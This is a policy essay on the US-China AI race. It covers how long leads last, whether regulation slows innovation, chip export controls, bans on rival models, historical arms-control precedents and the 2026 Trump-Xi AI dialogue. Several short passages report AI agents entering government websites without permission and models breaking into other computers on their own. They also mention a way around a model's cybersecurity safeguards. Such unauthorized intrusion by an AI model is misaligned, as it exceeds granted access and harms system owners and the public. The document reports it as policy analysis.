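Abiri lists other ways capability spreads. The price of running a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Almost two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, compared with 44% the year before. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and someone stole details of OpenAI's internal work the same year. People also carry knowledge with them, and 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

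This is good evidence that rivals catch up quickly, but only some of it bears on *k*. A Chinese engineer who studies a leaked American model depends on the Americans for new ideas, whereas one who finds a cheaper training method would have found it just as soon if American companies had paused. Abiri himself stresses that chip shortages forced Chinese developers to become more efficient. The more of their progress comes from such work, the lower *k* is and the more of its lead the United States would lose by delaying unilaterally.

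The steadiness of the lag suggests that *k* is well above zero. On Raschka's measure, the major open-weight models he lists stayed two to six months behind closed models from 2024 through 2026, even though closed models improved greatly. If followers had not learned from the leader, they would more likely have fallen further behind or overtaken it. However, both sides could also have kept pace because they read the same research and bought similar chips.

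### Do leads last?

Abiri's first argument against sacrificing safety for speed is that an advantage gained this way soon disappears. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, and on the mathematics test MATH it fell from 24.3 to 1.6. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China.

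The test scores exaggerate how far the gap closed. RedMonk (2026) calls a benchmark saturated once all or most models have effectively solved it, at which point it no longer measures relative capability. Two models that both score close to the maximum must have similar scores, even if one is far better at work the test does not include. The Stanford figures also stop just after the release of DeepSeek's R1, when *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap. Almost two years later, American companies were still ahead.

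Abiri is right that rivals soon match any particular model, but the leader has usually released a better one by then. Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". A country can therefore stay four months ahead for ten years, even though rivals soon match each model it releases. Someone could accept all of Abiri's evidence and still argue that this continuing lead is worth protecting.

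The evidence does undermine the hope that a brief speedup will decide the competition. In 2024 the United States had about ten times China's computing power and almost twelve times its private investment, yet these advantages produced a lead of only some months. Skipping safety tests would presumably add much less. This could change if self-improving AI makes the leader's advantage compound, so that a gap of four months becomes eight and then sixteen. As of December 2026, the published gaps don't show this, although they would not include any model that a laboratory kept private.

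### Do rules slow innovation?

Abiri's second argument is that well-designed rules need not slow companies down and may speed them up. He offers many examples, but their quality is very uneven.

The best-known example is the regulatory sandbox of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, in which young companies test new financial products under supervision. Abiri reports that it cut the time needed to get permission by 40%, and that participants raised about 15% more funding. But the 40% is a comparison with the FCA's normal procedure, so it shows that a good licensing process is faster than an ordinary one, not that licensing is faster than having no licence at all. The FCA also chose which companies could take part, so some might have attracted investors anyway.

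His figures on medicines have the same limitation. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set the agency deadlines and let it charge companies fees. This shows that giving a regulator more staff can matter more than loosening its rules. But a 9.9-month review of each AI model would still be longer than nearly every estimate of the American lead.

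IBM reported that common standards for documenting the origin of data cut the time needed to clear outside data for use by 58%. This evidence is closer to AI, though it is a company's account of its own programme. Abiri also treats a survey of institutional investors as early evidence on AI rules. In that survey, 57% named clear regulation as the main source of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

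He finds stronger support in environmental rules. California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles helped Tesla grow, partly because Tesla could sell credits to manufacturers that fell short. That rule created demand for the product the innovators were making. A requirement to test AI creates demand for better tests, which is useful, but it doesn't obviously create demand for more capable models.

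Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do damage. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and many stopped offering mortgages or other products.

Two careful studies found losses of this kind in other industries. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular. Halving the number of attempts therefore loses some that would have succeeded.

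Many duties under French labour law begin when a company has 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that number. Companies just below the threshold also respond less to new demand, apparently because growing would bring them under the rules. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%.

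Even an effect this large would shrink the lead slowly. If American AI progressed 5.4% more slowly, a year's progress would take about 12.7 months, or 0.7 months longer than it does now. With *k* at 0.5, the lead would shrink by about a third of a month each year, so a 7.5-month lead would last more than 20 years. Economists measured French innovation mostly by patents, so this calculation gives a sense of scale, not a forecast.

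Neither study applies well to frontier AI. Most of the apps that left Google's store belonged to small developers, for whom the fixed cost of a lawyer can exceed the revenue from an app. Anthropic and OpenAI spend billions of dollars on computing power, and the cost of a safety report is tiny in comparison. A company with 49 employees can avoid the French rules by not hiring anyone else, but an AI laboratory can't stay below California's threshold for training calculations and still build one of the world's best models.

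The studies are a better guide to what might happen to the thousands of smaller companies that build products on top of AI models. A European start-up that makes hiring software is in a similar position to an app developer in 2018. If rules halved the number of such start-ups, the country could lose much of the economic benefit of AI without losing any of its lead in frontier models. Even so, Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, argues that Europe trails in technology mainly for other reasons, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy.

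The most direct evidence about AI comes from China, and it doesn't fully support either side. Abiri reports that Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment in 2023. The case shows, as he argues, that Chinese companies also face regulation. It also shows that compulsory approval can delay a product for about as long as the entire American lead. But Baidu could keep developing the model while it waited to release it publicly. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once companies knew what documents to submit.

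For frontier AI, the design of a rule matters much more than the number of rules. Requiring a company to publish a report should delay its next model very little, but requiring it to wait for official approval could delay the model for months if the regulator is short of staff. The loss is greatest when the company is barred from using the model for its own research while it waits.

### Does deregulation make a country safer?

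Abiri cares most about the third argument. He says that even if deregulation produced a lasting lead, it would make the country less secure, because a lead offers no protection against many of the dangers of AI. In the near term he worries about disinformation and cyberattacks, within a few years about biological weapons, and after that about systems that nobody controls. Having the world's best image generator, for example, would not have helped the United States in May 2023, when a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices.

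The incidents of 2026 support him to some extent. The agents that entered American government websites without permission belonged to OpenAI, so the danger in that case came from the leader's own systems. Tighter controls on testing would have reduced that danger regardless of what China was doing.

His argument is weaker where attackers can choose their tools. Even if American law requires every image generator to mark its output, someone who wants to deceive American voters can download a foreign model that leaves no mark. Safeguards against hacking have the same problem. By Barry's estimate, open-weight models match the cyber skills of the best closed ones after six or seven months, and anyone can run them without a company watching. A domestic rule can't prevent that, but it can give banks, hospitals and software makers half a year to repair the weaknesses that the closed model has found.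 A short lead helps against hacking only if the country uses that time for defence.

Abiri admits that his conclusion depends on what a temporary lead can achieve. If one year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a decisive military advance, he writes, sacrificing safety might be rational. He doubts that a year's lead would do either, but he can't rule it out. Neither he nor his opponents can point to a case in which a few months' lead in AI had either effect.

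Some safety rules also protect the lead. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to guard its model weights better, because a thief who copied them would get the finished model without paying to train it. If there were a 20% chance in a given year that China would steal the best American model and wipe out a 7.5-month lead, the expected loss would be 1.5 months, as much as the United States would lose from a three-month delay at *k* = 0.5. If three months of security work prevented the theft, the expected savings would make up for the delay in the first year.

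## Which restrictions does rivalry encourage?

Rivalry gives governments a reason to adopt restrictions that slow their rivals, since these can protect a lead without speeding up their own companies. If American AI is 7.5 months ahead and a restriction delays Chinese developers by three months without delaying American ones, the lead grows to 10.5 months. The United States and China have both imposed such restrictions on chips and AI models, and American officials have reportedly tried to extend them to research.

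### How the chip controls work

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. The rules also covered the machines and design software that China would need to make such chips itself. Because nearly every advanced chip depends on American technology at some stage, the United States applies the rules even to chips that a factory in Taiwan makes for a Chinese customer. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rules "a genuine landmark" in relations between the United States and China.

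Officials have to define which chips are too powerful to export, and companies then design chips that fall just short of the definition. The 2022 definition covered chips with both high processing power and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions in China with slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials relied too heavily on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

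The Commerce Department tightened the thresholds in October 2023. In comments published by CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre described the aim as cutting off China's access to the best chips without unduly constraining American business. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less processing power but was good at inference (running a trained model).

### Selling chips or withholding them

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision by July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump personally, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Like Sacks, Huang argued for keeping China dependent on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the plan was to sell China enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". In a letter to Lutnick, security experts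 and former officials from Trump's first term called the sales "a strategic misstep".

Lutnick's remark angered Beijing. Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether, as Phenomenal World recounts. Within about half a year, Washington and then Beijing had blocked sales of the same chip, each to strengthen its own position.

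The American reversal reflected a real conflict between two aims as well as Nvidia's lobbying. The United States has to withhold chips to keep China short of computing power, but sell them to keep China dependent on American chips. In January 2026 the administration moved further towards selling by replacing its presumption against licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and enough supply for American buyers (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). By the government's measure of processing power, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, which the administration had blocked nine months earlier.

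### Renting what a company cannot buy

Chinese companies could also use American chips without bringing them into China. Quartz (2026) reported that some may have bought them through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls issued guidance reminding sellers that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates (BIS 2026). But a Chinese company could still legally rent time on chips in someone else's data center abroad.

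That gap became embarrassing in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). By August, American officials were also reviewing the legal rentals (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

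It was doubtful whether existing law let BIS regulate rentals directly. In January the House had passed a bill to settle the matter (explained in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but it had not become law. The rule of November 19, 2026 instead requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

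Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips. An operator can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked data centers, because their capacity counts together. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

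BIS (2026) made a point of saying in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies don't usually disown authorship of their own regulations, so the statement may reflect a continuing disagreement within the administration about selling to China.

### What the controls have achieved

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if the new rule cuts off all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

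If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, compared with six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Moonshot would therefore fall an average of three months further behind, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. China as a whole would lose less if Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek released strong models in between, though the rule applies to them too. Moonshot may also keep some of its overseas computing power, since it can apply for licences or rent amounts below the threshold.

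Many restricted chips reached China despite the earlier controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimated for the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about 750,000 to a million chips.

Chinese developers can partly make up for missing chips by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that American companies were clamping down on distillation just as the government restricted the chips.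 If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the clampdown or the chip restrictions were responsible.

The controls also cost American companies and their partners money. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths.

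Critics argue that the controls push China to build the industry that the United States wants to prevent. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets their orders and the money to improve its chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were supposed to keep Chinese chipmaking at 14 nanometres or above (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites Huawei and DeepSeek as evidence that even slowing Chinese companies is difficult.

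DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips with slower connections, which the controls allowed until October 2023. Phenomenal World presents DeepSeek's success as a dilemma for supporters of the controls, saying that DeepSeek either managed without American chips or got them despite the ban. But the chips DeepSeek reported using were American and legal at the time, which shows that the controls' first definition of a restricted chip was too loose. That is a reason to doubt how well officials designed the controls, but not to doubt that chips matter.

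The H20 affair also weakens the argument about self-sufficiency. When the United States offered to sell the chips again, the Chinese government told its companies to buy Chinese ones instead, so it evidently wanted independence whether or not Washington withheld supplies. Three years of controls may well have strengthened that preference, but the government would probably have built up Huawei without them. In the meantime, the controls at least deprive Chinese developers of better chips. If Moonshot's estimate is right, Chinese chips could not yet replace the ones it rents abroad.

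### Bans on the other side's models

Both countries also restrict each other's finished models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the Defense Department and other American agencies ban Chinese models from government systems. Some state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban to all government devices, as it did with TikTok. Industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that a presidential order could go further and cover critical infrastructure or federal contractors.

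Such a ban does little harm to government offices, because they can use American models. A wider ban would hurt American companies. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Chinese open models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

The security case depends on how people use the model. Someone who types a question into DeepSeek's own app sends it to a Chinese company. An American company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers sends nothing to China, so the remaining worry is hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code. Inspection could reduce that risk without a ban, although testers might miss a flaw that someone has hidden well. MacCarthy proposes certifying models from every country against the same safety standards.

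China had not approved any American model for public use by July 2026, and the American companies don't officially serve Chinese users. Many Chinese researchers still used the models through foreign proxies. The authorities tolerated this until they told users to remove Anthropic's software, citing security flaws.

China also tries to keep its own technology and experts at home. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. MacCarthy thought in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, but Moonshot was still able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1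 Pro on November 4.

### Eighteen days without Fable

All these measures mainly restrict what a country buys from or sells to its rival. In June 2026 the American government used the same legal tools against an American AI developer.

On June 12, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or to Mythos, the less restricted version of the model. The requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company took both models offline for everyone. According to Anthropic, officials worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation (Greenberg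 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

Two weeks later, Lutnick let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The Commerce Department withdrew the order completely on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). The administration opposed licensing AI, but for 18 days it had in effect required a licence for the strongest American model.

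The legal basis was weak. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter targeted the models themselves and didn't identify any output that export law controls. The head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global (2026)).

### The request to stop code-breaking research

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), only a small team coordinating with the agency was to do any further work.

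VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, added that the companies had been making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

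On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help to develop new attacks. The companies did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

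Fear of China can be a reason either to pause this research or to continue it. Suppose China has a 10% chance of finding a weakness on its own within a year, and a 20% chance of stealing the discovery if an American company makes it first. The American research then raises China's chance of learning about the weakness from 10% to 28%, which is a good reason to stop. But if China has a 60% chance of finding it on its own, the same risk of theft raises that only to 68%, and a pause would leave banks and hospitals without a warning that they probably need. The companies' argument depends on something like the second case. Probably only the intelligence agencies could know which case is closer to the truth, and they may not know either.

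### Does denying a rival lead to restraint at home?

Governments deny AI to a rival in order to protect or lengthen their lead. A government that limits its own developers accepts some risk to that lead in return for safety. Some measures aimed at a rival also affect domestic developers.

| Measure | Whom it was meant to stop | Effect on the country's own AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Chinese developers | Almost none; chip sellers and cloud companies lose business |
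| American bans on Chinese models in government | Chinese suppliers | Helps them by removing competitors |
| China's ban on buying Nvidia chips | American suppliers | Deprives them of better chips |
| American order on Fable and Mythos | Foreign users | Took two models off the market for up to 18 days |
| Reported NSA request | Foreign spies and code-breakers | Would pause one field of research |

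The Fable order is the best evidence that trying to deny a rival access to AI can lead a government to restrict it at home. Officials who fear that a rival will misuse a model have a reason to stop its domestic release, because a company can't easily block foreigners from a product with millions of users. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He said the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he didn't name. If he is right, American oversight is considerably stricter than the voluntary testing scheme suggests.

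Rivalry could also lead governments to impose security requirements on AI developers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, along with security standards for some data centers abroad (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025)). Protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service may mean isolating computers, vetting staff and limiting which researchers can work with a model, all of which slow research. A government could therefore slow frontier developers even if its only aim was to keep their work from China.

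So far the American government has not followed that route. The Trump administration never enforced the 2025 rule. In November 2026 it tightened the chip controls, which made access harder for Chinese companies, and in the same document formally abolished the export category for model weights, which removed a restriction on American companies. That category would have given an order like the one on Fable a firmer legal basis.

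Even strict security rules would address only part of the danger. They control who can access a model, but a model secured against theft may still break into other computers on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Secrecy can make that problem worse, because fewer outsiders can check what a company is building. The Cairo Review warned in 2025 that the American government and leading companies were moving towards closed development.

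Denial could also make restraint easier by lengthening the American lead, which Amodei treats as the limit on how much the United States can slow down. If the November rule put Chinese developers another three months behind, the United States could use those months for testing and keep its current lead. But the rule doesn't require American companies to do this, and Trump has already rejected a slowdown.

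## Could rival states restrict AI together?

In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. So bitter rivals can agree to restrict a technology that they all consider vital. But governments have also broken such agreements, or agreed to restrict only things they did not much want. Past cases differ mainly in how valuable the technology seemed and how easily one side could catch the other cheating.

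### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, during the Cold War, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the armed forces to destroy their stocks and limited research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, but the United States gave up little. Officials considered germs slow and unpredictable as weapons, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research could also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

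The states that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 agreed to give up biological weapons, but the treaty provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

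Opponents of an AI agreement can fairly cite this case, because the cheating was enormous and lasted almost two decades. Nixon's decision still looks sensible in hindsight, since the Soviet programme never seems to have given Moscow a usable advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. A country that secretly built much better AI might gain a lot more.

The lack of inspections also fed suspicion on the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying too. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. In 2001 the United States nevertheless rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching violators. AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

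### The nuclear test ban

The three nuclear powers first tried an informal pause in testing, which lasted from late 1958 until September 1961. The Soviet Union ended it with a long series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, and must have prepared for them during the pause.

Negotiations for a formal nuclear test ban stalled over underground tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

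The three countries kept to the treaty, apart from some radioactive leaks, and it greatly reduced fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after signing than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

An AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can see might have a similar result. If governments capped the size of data centers but not research into better training methods, laboratories would put more effort into that research.

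### The ozone layer and human cloning

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. They later agreed to phase CFCs out, and every country eventually joined. CFCs were useful, but chemical companies could develop substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cuts would bring Americans benefits more than 60 times the cost even if no other country followed. In the game described earlier, the United States was better off restricting CFCs regardless of what its rivals did. Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and rich members helped poor ones pay for the change.

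Scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and a year later they traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Many countries have restricted human cloning without a global treaty. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. Talks on a worldwide ban failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration. No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, although scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2017. But a cloned baby would give a country no military or economic advantage, so governments gave up little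 by banning it.

One researcher can still break a rule that governments accept. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A single breach of a ban on superintelligence might defeat the ban's purpose.

| Restriction | How valuable the technology seemed | Could others detect cheating? | Did it hold? |
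|---|---|---|---|
| American renunciation of biological weapons | Low, given nuclear weapons | Nixon did not make it depend on this | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Low to Washington, higher to Moscow | Hardly, without inspections | No, the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
| Partial test ban | High, but underground tests were a substitute | Yes, from abroad | Yes, among the original signatories |
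| Montreal Protocol | Moderate, with substitutes available | Yes, by measuring the air | Mostly |
| Bans on cloning babies | Very low | Only partly | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

### What the precedents leave out

Frontier AI is expected to be highly valuable, and outsiders can't easily observe its development. None of the cases in the table has both features. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer match. In it, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

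Companies, schools and hospitals already use AI every day, unlike the atomic bomb. So governments could not treat the whole technology as a weapon, as Nixon did with germs. They would have to separate the dangerous part from the rest, and keep moving the boundary as models improved.

The choice of cases also affects the answer. Supporters of a treaty tend to cite Montreal, and opponents cite the Soviet germ programme. Lists of successes include many technologies that armies had little use for. In 1899, for example, governments meeting in The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. Several major powers declined to renew the ban in 1907, when aircraft were becoming useful. Lists can also miss successes, because a weapon that nobody developed leaves historians little to study. Given these biases, four successes in a table of five cases don't mean that an AI agreement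 has an 80% chance of success.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither government's summary of the summit mentioned technological competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the talks planned for September would be the first on AI under Trump. American and Chinese officials had held AI talks once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024.

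Xi came to Washington on September 24. Late the next day, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two governments had set up a regular dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents (fact sheet quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

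The US and Chinese governments both announced the AI safety channel on September 26, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which also reported that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. An early report, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), had left some doubt about China's position because it attributed the agreement to the White House and noted that Beijing had not immediately commented.

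The fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That would presumably cover an attack by one country's AI agent on the other's power grid. It is less clear whether Washington would have to report a dangerous model that its developer had caught in time, since China might learn something from the report. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

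Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the test ban, so a modest measure like this can come before a larger one. But a channel is of little use if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

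### Trump's objection to working with China

Trump ruled out a larger agreement almost immediately. On September 26 he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He signed the voluntary accord with six American executives the same day.

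His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration was committed to dialogue but that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The September agreement is consistent with this position because it obliges neither country to restrict anything.

Trump's argument about the lead is strongest against sharing technology. An American company that gave Chinese engineers its training methods would lose something valuable. But a warning about a runaway agent, or an agreed limit on both countries' largest training runs, doesn't require handing over a model. A limit that slowed both sides equally would keep the leader in front, though it might bind American companies first and so slow them more.

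### From Washington to Shenzhen

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat broader dialogue, in which he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue still contained no commitment to slow AI development.

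Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent was slightly more specific. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The agreement extends a November 2024 statement in which Xi and Biden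 agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's claim that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" is only partly true. Armies do have a competitive reason to remove people from the process, because an air defence system that waits for an officer's approval may lose to one that does not. But the understanding was probably easy to reach, because governments also have a strong reason of their own to keep control of their weapons, and the word "major" leaves each of them plenty of room for interpretation.

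Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought both sides might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. Garekar judged in September that global cooperation on AI safety was unlikely before a major incident, and nothing the governments had agreed by early December contradicts that.

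### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders have been more willing than Trump to talk publicly about controlling AI. In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should coordinate against security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026). In September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had already contrasted Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

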